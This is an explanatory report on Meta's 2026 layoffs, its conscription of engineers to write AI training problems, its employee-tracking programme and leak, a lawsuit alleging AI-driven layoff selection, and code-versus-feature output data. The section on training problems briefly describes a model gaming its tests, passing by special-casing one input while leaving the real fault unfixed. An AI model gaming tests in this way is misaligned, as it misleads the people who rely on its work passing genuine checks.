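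On 17 April, Reuters' *Meta targets May 20 for first wave of layoffs* (2026) gave the date and a first-round figure of about 10%. Only one of its three sources gave the figure, which turned out to be correct. All three said that more layoffs would follow in the second half of the year, but that the date and size were undecided. They added that executives might adjust their plans as they saw how AI capabilities developed. This is the closest thing to evidence that the second round depended on how well the agents worked, but planning to watch AI's progress is much weaker than setting a target that the agents had to meet. Meta declined to comment this time.

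Six days later Janelle Gale confirmed the first round in a memo to staff. In the text Business Today (2026) printed, she wrote that Meta would normally "nail down more details" before such an announcement but that the news had leaked. NPR's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) reported that Bloomberg had also published the memo and that a Meta spokesperson had confirmed it was accurate.

Meta would not tell individuals whether they were affected until 20 May, according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Biggest Layoff of 2026 Is Confirmed to Start Next Month* (2026). So about 78,000 people waited 27 days to find out which 8,000 of them would lose their jobs. According to Fortune (2026), they had already spent much of the year worrying about cuts, and Gale acknowledged that the memo put "everyone in an uneasy state". The early warning gave people time to save money or look for other work, but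 it also gave the nine in ten who would stay a reason to do so.

### Who lost their jobs, and on what terms

Meta told employees to work from home and emailed the layoff notices early in the morning, at 4 a.m. local time in at least one region. The layoffs affected engineering and product teams most, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting.

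The playbook would have turned these teams into pods, and Meta may have targeted them for that reason. But engineers are probably Meta's largest group of employees, so they would also have lost the most jobs in a uniform 10% cut. Determining whether Meta targeted these teams would require knowing what share of each function it laid off.

Tronco writes that the layoffs hit managers disproportionately, which fits the plan to have one unit head oversee 30 to 50 people. Meta moved some other managers to Applied AI as individual contributors. In July, 26 employees sued over how Meta had chosen people for the layoffs.

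Besides the 8,000, Meta laid off thousands of people in Reality Labs, sales and recruiting between the start of 2026 and mid-April, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Cut 10% of Global Staff in May, Reuters Reports* (2026).

Meta offered at least four months' pay plus two weeks for every year worked, according to *Meta is laying off 10% of its entire staff next month* (2026), a news report on the memo reposted by the blog Business News Orange County. An employee with five years at Meta would get a little over six months' pay. Meta recorded $1.18 billion of severance expenses for the May round in its second-quarter accounts, or roughly $147,500 per person laid off.

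### The reasons Meta gave

Gale wrote in an April memo that the layoffs were meant to "run the company more efficiently" and to "offset the other investments we're making". Neither reason amounts to a claim that AI was already doing the work of the people who would leave. Executives elsewhere had been more direct. When the payments company Block cut nearly half its staff in February, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, pointed to AI tools, Paul and colleagues wrote.

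The sources for the March report had mentioned AI only as something Meta was preparing for. If agents had already taken over the work, the smaller teams should have coped from the first week. They might well struggle until the agents improved if Meta was saving money or cutting in anticipation of better agents. Orosz's account of teams struggling with their workloads fits these motives better, although he describes only some teams.

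The May layoffs were smaller than either of Meta's previous two large rounds, and the company was under much less financial pressure to make them. It cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022 and announced another 10,000 cuts about four months later, after its share price had collapsed and its pandemic-era growth forecasts had proved wrong. In 2025, it made a profit of $60 billion on more than $200 billion of revenue, according to Reuters.

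Like the larger cuts in the plan, the layoffs saved little compared with what Meta was investing. At the $300,000 per employee assumed earlier, the 8,000 layoffs save $2.4 billion a year and the 6,000 unfilled positions another $1.8 billion. Together that is 3 to 4% of the $115 billion to $135 billion of capital expenditure that Meta expected for 2026 at the time of the memo, according to Fortune (2026). Before the end of April, Meta raised both ends of that forecast by $10 billion, more than twice the combined annual savings.

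This comparison is somewhat unfair to Meta, since the savings recur every year. A salary also reduces profit in the year Meta pays it, while the cost of a data centre is spread over the years it is in use, as depreciation. Depreciation and amortization, a similar charge for assets such as patents, came to $6.36 billion in the second quarter, about $2 billion more than a year earlier. The layoffs would save around $600 million a quarter, or about 30% of that increase. So Gale's second reason is believable, since the layoffs could protect Meta's profit a little.

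### What the cuts did to teams

Meta's existing teams shrank by more than the 10% of employees it laid off, because it also moved 7,000 people out of them. Including the 8,000 layoffs, 15,000 people left their teams within a few months, or 19% of the 77,986 employees that Meta (2026) reported for the end of March.

The losses of up to 30% in some engineering units, and of 30 to 40% in the teams Orosz describes, are plausible because they were only about one and a half to two times the average of 19%. If some large units lost hardly anyone, the others must have lost more than 19%. For example, if units with a third of the staff had lost no one, the rest would have lost 29% on average, and a loss of 30% would have been typical among them.

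In a June memo, Zuckerberg wrote that creating new roles for transferred employees had "allowed us to shrink the size of teams", since Meta could move some people back if it had made mistakes, according to International Business Times UK's *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'*. By this reasoning, a little under half of the reduction in team size was reversible. An engineer who had moved to Applied AI could return to an overstretched team and would still know its code, but Meta would have to hire and train a newcomer to replace someone it had laid off.

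Teams also lost colleagues they were expecting, because Meta closed 6,000 open positions. Filling those positions would have increased its workforce from about 78,000 people to 84,000. Without them, and after 8,000 layoffs, the total is 70,000, 17% fewer than Meta had planned. A manager with two approved vacancies and one layoff would have ended up three people short of the plan, though only one person had left.

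### Meta's headcount after May

Meta reported 75,472 employees for 30 June, only 1% fewer than a year earlier, because the count still included the people it had laid off in May. They were probably still in their notice period. US federal law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and 60 days from 20 May ended on 19 July, so someone could have stopped working in May and still been an employee on 30 June. Meta expected most of the 8,000 to drop out of the count by the end of September, so a minority might be counted even longer.

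The fall of about 2,500 between March and June therefore had almost nothing to do with the May round. It came from resignations and other departures that Meta didn't replace. If the people laid off in May are no longer counted as employees, Meta's workforce shrank by about 11,400 over the first half of the year, to roughly 67,500. About 3,400 of them (30%) left for reasons other than the May layoffs. Some had probably lost their jobs in the smaller layoffs before May. Others may have resigned because they expected worse to come, but it isn't possible to tell how many from the totals.

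If all 8,000 had left by 30 September and new hires had exactly replaced everyone else who left, Meta would have had about 67,500 employees on that date. A higher number could mean Meta was hiring again or some of the 8,000 were still serving their notice. A lower number would mean other employees were leaving faster than Meta replaced them.

In the second quarter, Meta's share-based compensation, the part of pay that employees receive as company stock, rose 58% from a year earlier to $7.66 billion, although the reported headcount had fallen slightly. The increase fits Meta's plan to spend part of the savings on large pay packages for top AI engineers. But the figure also depends on the share price when Meta granted the stock, so the packages may explain only some of the increase.

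Total costs kept rising after the departures began to take effect. Meta (2026) reported costs of $51.6 billion for the third quarter, up 68% from a year earlier. About $9.9 billion of those costs came from a settlement with state attorneys general over the safety of young users, judging by the profit figures with and without the settlement in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Excluding the settlement, costs rose by 36%, faster than revenue. Capital expenditure was $34.9 billion for the quarter, and free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion.

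## Employees used to train AI agents

While Meta was shrinking its product teams in the spring of 2026, it began using its employees to produce training data for AI. It moved thousands of them to a new division, Applied AI, where many wrote and checked software problems used to train its AI models. It also installed software on US employees' work computers that recorded what they typed and clicked, so that agents could learn to use a computer the way people do.

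### What a model learns from a software problem

Maher Saba, a vice president in Reality Labs and a longtime lieutenant of Bosworth, set up Applied AI in March. In the founding memo, he promised a "data engine that helps our models get better, faster", according to Briefly's *Meta is forming a new AI engineering org for its superintelligence push*. The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division* reports that one team would build tools and interfaces, and another would work on tasks, data collection and evaluations. Saba justified the investment by pointing to recent gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error.

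The login page that rejects accented letters can also become a training problem. An engineer describes the fault and packs the faulty code, with everything needed to run it, into a container (a sealed environment that behaves the same on any machine). The engineer also writes tests that pass only if the fault is gone. The model then attempts several repairs, and a program runs the tests on each one. Training makes the model more likely to work the way it did in the attempts that passed. Since nobody has to read every attempt, Meta can use one good problem many times.

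The tests must be written carefully because the model learns to do whatever passes them. If they check only the letter é, a model can pass by adding an exception for é and leaving ü broken. If they accept only one way of writing the fix, good solutions will fail. Avoiding both mistakes takes someone who knows how real software fails.

The problems also have to be the right difficulty, because some common training methods compare a model's attempts at the same problem, and the model learns nothing if all the attempts pass or all fail. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* and makes *k* attempts, the chance of a mixed result is 1 − *p*^*k* − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With eight attempts, this is about 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, but only about 8% for one it solves 1% or 99% of the time. As models improve, old problems become too easy and engineers have to write harder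 ones.

AI systems can write such problems too. *Conscripting engineers to make training data won't push AI* (2026), an essay on Meta's new division, argues that AI-generated data works well until a model has to surpass the systems that produced it. After that, it says, progress on hard coding tasks needs new problems written by people that don't exist online. This limit may be less strict than it sounds, because a model can learn from an AI-written problem as long as the tests are sound, though somebody still has to check them.

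Meta used its own engineers instead of contractors because it believed their intelligence was "significantly higher", according to The Free Press Journal. Orosz reports that vendors offer developers more than $100 an hour for such work, or over $200,000 for a full year. At the $300,000 per employee assumed earlier, Meta's own engineers would cost up to one and a half times as much, before counting the vendor's fee. Meta was already paying their salaries, though, so the larger loss was probably the work they stopped doing for Facebook and Instagram.

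### From volunteers to a "draft"

Saba first asked for volunteers, but by 9 April he was telling selected engineers that they had to move, according to a second memo reported in Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026). He wrote that Meta was moving "our strongest talent" and "therefore, the transfers aren't optional." Employees called the transfers "the draft". In May, Meta told managers to present the division as a priority that came "directly from Mark" and said that people who joined would be safe from the layoffs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. The State of AI says the alternative to transferring was to leave the company.

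Press figures for the size of the move don't all count the same people. Gale's figure of 7,000 covered transfers to four new groups, which SiliconANGLE's *Meta shifts 7,000 employees into four new AI units* (2026) lists as Applied AI Engineering, Agent Transformation Accelerator XFN, Central Analytics and Enterprise Solutions. WIRED's *‘Tell Him He’s a Piece of Shit’* (2026) gives about 6,500 for Applied AI alone. Orosz gives the same number for a unit called Agent Data Optimisation (ADO). The essay on the new division treats ADO as the internal name for Applied AI, which is probably right, though ADO could also be the data-producing part of it.

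| Figure | What it counts | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 2,000 | People in Applied AI | 20 May | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 7,000 | People moved, or about to move, to all four groups | 18 May | SiliconANGLE |
| About 6,500 | Engineers and product managers in Applied AI | June | WIRED |
| 4,000 to 5,000 | Software engineers in ADO | June | Orosz |

The 7,000 and the 6,500 therefore overlap heavily but are not the same people. Subtracting one from the other doesn't give the size of the three smaller groups, because Applied AI may also include people who weren't among the 7,000. The jump from 2,000 to 6,500 within a month is plausible, since Meta was still notifying people of transfers on 20 May, according to HR Reporter's *Meta reassigning 7,000 workers to AI roles amid layoffs*. The 6,500 figure comes from journalists who relied largely on anonymous employees, and Meta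 has not published it.

Orosz puts the number of engineers at Meta at around 25,000, so the 4,000 to 5,000 transferred to the data unit made up 16% to 20% of them. In June he wrote that core teams had to give up 30 to 50% of their engineers, with infrastructure and security hit especially hard. In August he put the loss for infrastructure and product teams at 20 to 30%. The June range can't apply to the whole company, because if the affected teams lost 40% on average, they had 10,000 to 12,500 engineers before the transfers, at most half of Meta's total. The August range fits transfers from most teams.

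### The work, and why people called it rote

According to Orosz, an engineer on a typical assignment thought of a task for an AI model, wrote the tests, packaged everything in a container, and then read the model's code and gave feedback, often comparing several models. The feedback is useful because code can pass every test and still be hard for the next engineer to understand. Less often, people did simpler labelling, such as building a website and judging whether it looked good.

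Accounts differ on how hard the work was. Orosz says that it isn't easy and needs good software engineers, but becomes repetitive very quickly. One employee, who wrote puzzles to test how reliably various companies' models could solve them, told WIRED that some of the tasks were easy compared with building software. Both accounts may be accurate, since the assignments varied. Employees and Orosz's contacts complained mainly of monotony. Engineers in Applied AI finished one problem and started the next, without seeing people use their work as an engineer on Instagram can. Another employee told WIRED, "you barely interact with anyone, you just have these tasks every week."

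Meta's engineers were also used to choosing their work. For most of the company's history, new hires picked a team after a six-week training programme and could easily move later. Meta began restricting this choice around 2024, but long-serving engineers remembered it. Executives had then assigned them to work that many considered menial and feared would damage their careers. Some of the anger was therefore about losing control over their jobs, and more interesting work would not have removed it.

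One engineer told Orosz that the work became motivating and interesting with some variety in the technologies, and expected more ordinary software engineering later. WIRED's claim of widespread dissatisfaction rests on three anonymous employees, one of whom thought "almost all" colleagues seemed unhappy. Three people are too few to represent 6,500, but the internal posts that Reuters saw, in which many employees called the work rote, also support the claim.

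In its defence, Meta says the data helped train a model it released in July 2026. This is possible even though the division was new, because developers can add this kind of data late in a model's training. But most of the 6,500 people joined after 20 May, so they had at most ten weeks to contribute. Meta doesn't seem to have published an estimate of how much the data helped. To get one, it would have to train a version of the model without the data and compare the two.

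### The option to go back

Meta soon relaxed the mandatory reassignments. In a memo of 12 June, Zuckerberg called the data work transitional and promised to find new roles for engineers who were stuck in it, according to *Conscripting engineers to make training data won't push AI*. Later that month, Meta adopted a policy that a spokesperson said gave employees more flexibility, The State of AI reports. Executives then let some of the reassigned engineers return to their previous teams, Politis writes.

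The number who went back isn't known. The essay predicted that the unit would shrink to about 4,600 people by the end of 2026, but only partly through transfers. Others would resign, and Meta would reclassify some of the data work as ordinary engineering. So a smaller Applied AI would not mean that Facebook and Instagram had recovered the engineers they lost.

### How recordings teach an agent to use a computer

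Meta announced the second programme, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), to US employees in April. The software recorded mouse movements, click locations, keystrokes and screen content. Meta explained in the announcement that AI models were good at coding but still struggled with things like "choosing from dropdowns and keyboard shortcuts" (quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026).

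Suppose an employee enters a country in a travel form. The software captures an image of the form and then the click on the country menu. It next captures an image of the open menu, then the letter P, which jumps to the countries that start with P, then two presses of the down arrow and the Enter key. Each image and the action that followed it make one training example. Training adjusts the model to predict the action from the image. After enough examples from many programs, the model can make a good guess at where to click on an unfamiliar form.

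Screen content is essential because keystrokes such as "down arrow, down arrow, Enter" are meaningless without a record of which menu was open. But the recordings don't show what the person was trying to do. Someone, or another AI model, has to work out afterwards which actions belonged to a task such as booking travel, and separate them from moments when the employee opened the wrong window or checked the news. The recordings also lack the final test that Applied AI's problems include, so a model trained on a recording of a clumsy method learns that method.

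An AI agent that gets 99% of its actions right, and can't recover from a mistake, completes a 50-action task only about 60% of the time (0.99^50). At 99.8%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. The need for such accuracy may be why Meta wanted to record so much ordinary office work. Its executives argued that employees were the best examples for the systems to learn from, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. Meta could have asked for volunteers or paid people to perform set tasks, which would also have included each person's goal in the training data. But set tasks would probably have missed much of the variety of real work.

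### Refusing, pausing and the privacy objections

At first US employees couldn't refuse. Executives had an opt-out that others didn't, according to the staff petition, *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, which more than 1,800 people eventually signed. Orosz understood from engineers that Meta had not introduced the software in the UK because of data protection rules there. British employees' messages to American colleagues would still be recorded when they appeared on those colleagues' screens.

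In early June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions. In a memo about these changes, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*, Meta said it was confident in its original privacy protections, which it said had gone through "several layers of risk review". It also acknowledged complaints about personal data and battery life. According to the petition, employees had asked which privacy reviews Meta had carried out but did not receive a completed one. Meta may have done the reviews without sharing them, but employees could not judge how thorough they were.

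Their main objection was that the software would inevitably collect sensitive information, such as passwords, credit card details, immigration documents, social security numbers and health information. In 2024, Ireland's data protection regulator had already fined Meta €91 million for storing users' passwords in plain text. Pausing the software helps someone who is about to log in to a bank, but it doesn't help much when a colleague unexpectedly writes about an illness, and it doesn't affect the copy of the message on the colleague's own screen.

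The petition also cited employees' rights under California's privacy laws to find out what data a company holds about them, to correct or delete it, and to limit its use. These rights are weaker than a general right to refuse collection, so the petition did not show that the programme was illegal. But the right to deletion would be hard to satisfy fully, because deleting a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

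### The leak that stopped the programme

On Monday 22 June a Meta engineer warned colleagues in an internal security notice that databases of MCI recordings had been open to anyone inside the company. The exposed material included private conversations and performance data, according to *Facebook employee data exposed in Meta's own surveillance program* (Bellamy, 2026). Meta paused the whole programme after employees filled internal forums with criticism.

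Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told WIRED that the company had designed the programme carefully and had "no indication at this time" that employees had improperly accessed any data. Clayton said this at the start of Meta's investigation, so improper access remained possible. The leak showed that the protections Meta had defended three weeks earlier were inadequate. Employees had worried mostly about what the software collected, but the failure was in controlling who could open the files afterwards, and a pause button could not have prevented it.

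Meta had not restarted the tracking by mid-September. Business Standard, citing Business Insider, reports that Meta described the programme as suspended, not cancelled, and indicated that participation would be optional if it came back. Meta has not explained how it used the recordings it already had, or whether it trained any model on them. Its defence about the July model concerns the software problems from Applied AI, so there is no public evidence that the tracking produced anything useful.

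### Whether employees were training their replacements

Many employees believed that both programmes would teach AI systems to do their jobs. Meta's plans largely support that belief. Project OT was meant to give much of their work to AI, and Saba had told staff in March that the end goal was for agents to do most of the building, testing and shipping of Meta's products while people monitored them, Reuters reported. Four employees told the New York Times that one programme, Applied AI, would use the tracking data from the other to build AI tools.

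It is less clear that Meta meant to replace the people who produced the data. It had promised employees in Applied AI that they would be safe from the May layoffs. A better coding model would also be valuable to Meta even if it never laid off another engineer, because Meta could sell agents to other companies. No known document shows that Meta cut a person's job because of the recordings or problems that person produced.

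It is also very unlikely that anyone lost their job in May to an agent trained this way, because Meta announced the tracking only in April and most of Applied AI's staff arrived around the time of the layoffs or later. The first cuts such agents could realistically have influenced were in the cancelled November round.

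## The lawsuit over how people were chosen for layoff

On 13 July 2026, 26 of the people Meta laid off in May sued the company in the federal court for the Northern District of California, claiming that AI helped choose who would be laid off. They filed anonymously, and all of them had taken, requested or received approval for legally protected leave in the previous 24 months, according to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*. The case appears to be the first against a major US company over the use of AI in layoffs. By late August the judge had not decided whether AI played any part in the selection.

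### What the plaintiffs allege

In the complaint, quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Meta "did not assemble the termination list through the considered judgment of managers" but used a "constellation" of internal AI systems to score, rank and select people. These included Metamate, the company's AI assistant; "second-brain" agents, which employees had trained on their own messages and documents; and software that helped with performance reviews. Meta also had dashboards that showed how many tokens (the small pieces of text a language model processes) each employee used and, according to the plaintiffs, sorted people into stages such as "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled".

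The plaintiffs also allege that Meta calculated productivity scores from keystrokes, screen content, mouse activity, browser history and emails (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). This allegation is the hardest to reconcile with the timeline, because Meta announced its activity tracking only in April. If the plaintiffs mean that programme, it had collected at most seven weeks of recordings when Meta sent the layoff notices on 20 May, a much shorter period than performance reviews cover.

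It is also unclear how an assistant such as Metamate would rank anyone. A manager could have asked it to summarise each team member's achievements, and the summary would probably have listed less for someone who had been away for half the year. But a manager who decides after reading a summary is still using judgment, which the plaintiffs say was missing.

About half the plaintiffs had taken leave for pregnancy or to care for family. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, count eight women who took maternity or pregnancy-related leave, four men who took parental leave, and a woman who cared for a relative and later took bereavement leave. Others took medical leave. One man alleges a manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected for the coming layoffs. If true, this would help his case even if Meta used no AI,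 because a person made the threat.

### How a score can fall without anyone intending it

According to the complaint, many of the scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone who is away, Fortune (2026) reports. For example, if a company lays off whichever of three engineers made the fewest code changes in half a year, one who was on leave for part of that time is more likely to be chosen. The main argument therefore doesn't require a hostile manager or a system designed to find people on leave.

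| Engineer | Months at work | Code changes per month at work | Total for the half-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 20 | 120 |
| B, on leave for three months | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| C | 6 | 12 | 72 |

B gets as much done in each month worked as A and far more than C, but has the lowest total and so loses the job. The software may not record why B was away. If the company divided each person's total by the months they worked, B would tie with A, and C would come last.

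Dividing by months works less well for AI adoption, because people's use of the tools was probably rising. Suppose a typical employee uses 1 million tokens in January and a million more each month, reaching 6 million in June, for a monthly average of 3.5 million. A colleague who returns from leave in April and learns at the same pace uses 1, 2 and 3 million tokens in the months through June. That person's average is 2 million, so they still look like a reluctant user of AI after the correction.

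The plaintiffs say Meta neither paused its systems while people were on leave nor adjusted their scores afterwards. If so, their scores would have fallen much as in these examples. That alone would not show that the scores influenced the layoffs, which Meta denies.

### Whether people on leave were more likely to lose their jobs

To show that the effect occurred, the plaintiffs would need to compare the layoff rate among employees who took leave with the rate among other employees. They allege that Meta "disproportionately selected" people who took leave, but press and law-firm accounts of the complaint give neither rate.

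The number of plaintiffs doesn't show whether Meta discriminated. If one in ten of Meta's roughly 78,000 employees had taken protected leave in the previous two years, a 10% layoff that ignored leave would still have included about 780 people who had taken it, far more than the 26 plaintiffs.

The comparison would be fairly easy with the full layoff list. On the same assumptions, chance alone would move the figure of 780 by more than about 50 only one time in 20. If Meta had laid off 1,000 leave-takers, chance would be a very poor explanation. An analyst would still have to compare people in similar jobs, because the layoffs hit engineering and product teams hardest, and people on those teams may take leave more or less often than others.

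Even a large excess wouldn't prove that AI caused it, because managers may have been more willing to give up someone they hadn't seen for four months.

### The laws behind the claims

The complaint contains 21 claims under federal and state law. The most obviously relevant law is the Family and Medical Leave Act, which lets eligible employees take up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year, for instance for a serious illness or a new child, and then return to their job. It doesn't protect them from a layoff that would have happened anyway, but an employer can't count the leave against them. An employer that ranked people by the totals in the table would be counting B's leave against B, even if it didn't intend to.

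The Americans with Disabilities Act bans discrimination against disabled people who can do the job and requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for them. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and the Pregnancy Discrimination Act ban discrimination based on sex and pregnancy, while the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act requires adjustments for pregnant employees. The plaintiffs also rely on leave and disability laws in California, Washington, New York and other states.

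They also claim disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others. The employer can defend the rule by showing that the job and the business require it. Meta could easily argue that an engineer's output is relevant to a layoff, but it would find it much harder to defend a total that counts three months of leave as three months of no output.

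The plaintiffs also allege that Meta broke recent California and New York City rules by failing to test its AI systems for bias. New York City wrote its law for tools that screen job applicants and candidates for promotion, so it does not clearly apply to layoffs. And if Meta did not use AI to choose whom to lay off, as it maintains, it had no selection system to test.

### Meta's answer

Meta rejects the claims. Its spokesperson Tracy Clayton said, "Workforce management and organizational decisions were and are made by people, not AI," according to Disability Scoop's *Meta Accused Of Using AI To Target Workers With Disabilities For Layoff* (2026).

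In court, Meta relied on a declaration by Linh Doan, a human-resources director. Doan stated that business leaders chose people for layoff by job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. She also stated that AI made none of the selection decisions and that Meta chose none of the plaintiffs because of leave or disability. Meta also denied basing layoffs or performance reviews on employees' AI usage, Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is*.

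The denial about reviews is hard to reconcile with Semafor's report in March that Meta was counting the use of AI tools in performance reviews. Meta may mean only that it didn't count tokens, or that the ratings it used in May were older than the change. This matters because past ratings are among Doan's criteria. If someone's rating fell because they were on leave, a manager who relied on it would let the leave affect the layoff decision, even without opening a dashboard. That wouldn't happen if Meta skipped the period of leave and used an earlier rating. The reported parts of the declaration don't show which happened.

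Meta had also told Reuters that people, not AI, decide ratings and promotions, but that statement doesn't cover layoffs. Clayton's statement does, though a decision "made by people" can still depend heavily on software. A manager who receives a ranked list and approves laying off the bottom tenth has formally made the choice, even if the ranking largely determined it. The human-resources tool for identifying "Irreplaceable Talent" that TechSpot described might have produced such a ranking, but there is no public evidence that it used AI or that anyone used it for the May round.

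None of this shows that Doan's account is false. Nobody had cross-examined Doan, a Meta employee, but the account is more direct evidence of how Meta drew up the list than anything the plaintiffs could offer.

### Why the judge let the layoffs go ahead

The plaintiffs had signed agreements to take disputes with Meta to private arbitration, where an arbitrator, not a court, decides each person's case. The agreements contain an exception for temporary court orders. Employers and employees usually use such exceptions in disputes over stolen trade secrets or poached clients, but the plaintiffs used theirs to ask Judge William Orrick to keep them in their jobs until the arbitrators had ruled.

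Meta cut off the plaintiffs' access to its systems on 20 May but kept them on the payroll, with the first of them due to leave it on 22 July (Carrier Management, 2026). Because they had little time, they asked for a temporary restraining order, which is an emergency measure, and a preliminary injunction, which would last longer.

Orrick refused the restraining order on 17 July. He wrote that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits" but had not shown that they were likely to win. Their lawyers said the order confirmed that "the core of this case is moving forward". That reading is generous, because "serious questions" is a lower standard than likely success and means only that the claims deserve a proper examination. *Wave of the Future* (Black, 2026) reports that Orrick found the evidence on Meta's alleged use of AI insufficient because the plaintiffs "were not in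 the rooms where it happened".

According to Wiessner, Orrick said he had to take Meta at its word because the plaintiffs had no evidence to rebut it. He added that discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence, would be needed to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses.

The plaintiffs also had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money or a later ruling couldn't repair. "There's no do-over for bonding with a new baby", their lawyer Barbara Cowan told Orrick at the hearing. Meta's lawyer Erin Connell replied that the plaintiffs would lose only the employer's subsidy for their health insurance, not the insurance itself, and could recover such losses if they won. Orrick largely agreed with Meta, ruling that an arbitrator could later compensate people for lost insurance, leave and unvested shares.

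Four of the plaintiffs had work visas sponsored by Meta. After losing their jobs, they would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the United States. For someone whose job ended on 22 July, that period would end on 20 September, probably long before an arbitrator ruled. Orrick wrote that these conditions "likely constitute irreparable harm and may warrant injunctive relief", as quoted in Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. He ordered Meta to explain by 23 July how and why it had selected the four.

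On 10 August Meta also opposed the injunction, arguing that it would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent for business operations", according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026). Meta said the plaintiffs could get everything they wanted in the arbitrations they had already begun. Their demands could include reinstatement, back pay and lost shares, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

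At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick indicated that he would probably refuse the injunction. Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that the evidence so far had not persuaded Orrick that the plaintiffs were likely to win, and that he thought arbitration probably suited their claims better. This was a stronger signal against the plaintiffs than the July order, but Orrick did not find that Meta had chosen people lawfully.

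### What arbitration can and can't reveal

The plaintiffs may get the evidence they lack in arbitration. Their lawyers said that "Meta holds virtually all the relevant information" and publicly asked current and former employees to share what they knew. Orrick noted that the plaintiffs could pursue their request for an independent audit of the layoff decisions in arbitration. An auditor with the full list could compare employees who took leave with other employees, and could check what information managers had when they chose whom to lay off.

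But each plaintiff has to bring a separate claim, and an arbitrator might think that one person's case doesn't justify making Meta hand over data on 8,000 layoffs. Different arbitrators could also reach different conclusions about the same selection process. Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer who spoke to Black, thinks the odds are "heavily stacked" against the plaintiffs because arbitrators tend to favour companies that appear before them repeatedly. Companies usually defend arbitration as faster and cheaper than court.

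Arbitration is also confidential, so the public may never see the evidence about Meta. Christine Webber, a lawyer for employees who isn't involved in the case, told Wiessner that even someone who proved a system was discriminatory would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees". Anyone else Meta laid off in May with the same complaint would have to gather the evidence again. By contrast, the best-known US case about AI in employment, against the software company Workday, is in open court because the job applicants who sued had no arbitration agreement with the company. They allege that its software unlawfully filtered them out by race, age and disability, which Workday denies.

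## Much more code, few more features

Project OT could only work if agents let a few people do the work of a much larger team. The best public evidence on this is an internal post by Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the post to early June. Bosworth wrote that code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% from a year earlier, while changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen 36%. A code change is one submitted edit to the software, whether it adds a new screen or corrects a spelling mistake.

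Reuters also found in internal posts that major technical and security incidents had risen 40% from the previous year, and that the time employees spent resolving them had risen 70%. TechSpot gives no author or date for these figures. Meta declined to comment on the data, according to The Next Web, so outsiders don't know how the company counts features or incidents.

### What the percentages imply

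A rise of 220% means 3.2 times as many code changes. Suppose in some period a year earlier Meta made 1,000 changes, shipped 100 features and had 10 major incidents, which took 1,000 hours to resolve. These starting numbers are invented, but the ratios in the last column don't depend on them.

| | Year earlier | 2026 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code changes | 1,000 | 3,200 | 3.20 |
| Features | 100 | 136 | 1.36 |
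| Features per 1,000 changes | 100 | 42.5 | 0.43 |
| Incidents per 1,000 changes | 10 | 4.4 | 0.44 |
| Incidents per 100 features | 10 | 10.3 | 1.03 |
| Staff hours per incident | 100 | 121 | 1.21 |

The number of features per code change fell by more than half, and was much lower still for the additional changes. In the example, 2,200 extra changes came with 36 extra features, or about 16 per 1,000 changes, compared with 100 per 1,000 before.

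Incidents per change also fell by more than half, but this doesn't show that the agents' code was safer, because making thousands of harmless edits would also lower the rate. The total number of incidents, which is what matters to someone locked out of Instagram, rose slightly faster than the number of features.

Each incident took 21% more staff time. The incidents may have been worse, or the people on call may have known less about the code because an agent had written it or Meta had moved the engineer who understood it. The effect on Meta depends on how much time employees spent on major incidents before the rise, which isn't public. If they had spent 2% of their time, a 70% rise would take that to 3.4%, which hardly matters. If they had spent 10%, it would rise to 17%, and each person would lose another third of a day every week.

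A 36% increase in features is a good result for one year, but far less than Project OT needed. Meta's reported headcount at the end of June was only 1% lower than a year before, so features per employee probably rose by about 36% too. With that gain, a team could lose 26% of its people (1 − 1/1.36) and still ship as many features as it did a year earlier. That is less than half of the 60% cut in the most drastic scenarios.

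### Why the ratios are rough

Dividing features by code changes compares two different kinds of work. Most changes to internal platforms and infrastructure, the tools and systems underneath the apps, are not meant to give users anything new. An engineer who has an agent replace an outdated function in 3,000 places may save colleagues a lot of trouble without adding a feature.

Accounts of the Reuters report differ on what grew by 36%. The Next Web and Politis say it was the number of changes that reached users, while TechSpot says it was the number of features. One feature can take dozens of changes, so if engineers had started submitting smaller changes, the number reaching users could have risen without any more features.

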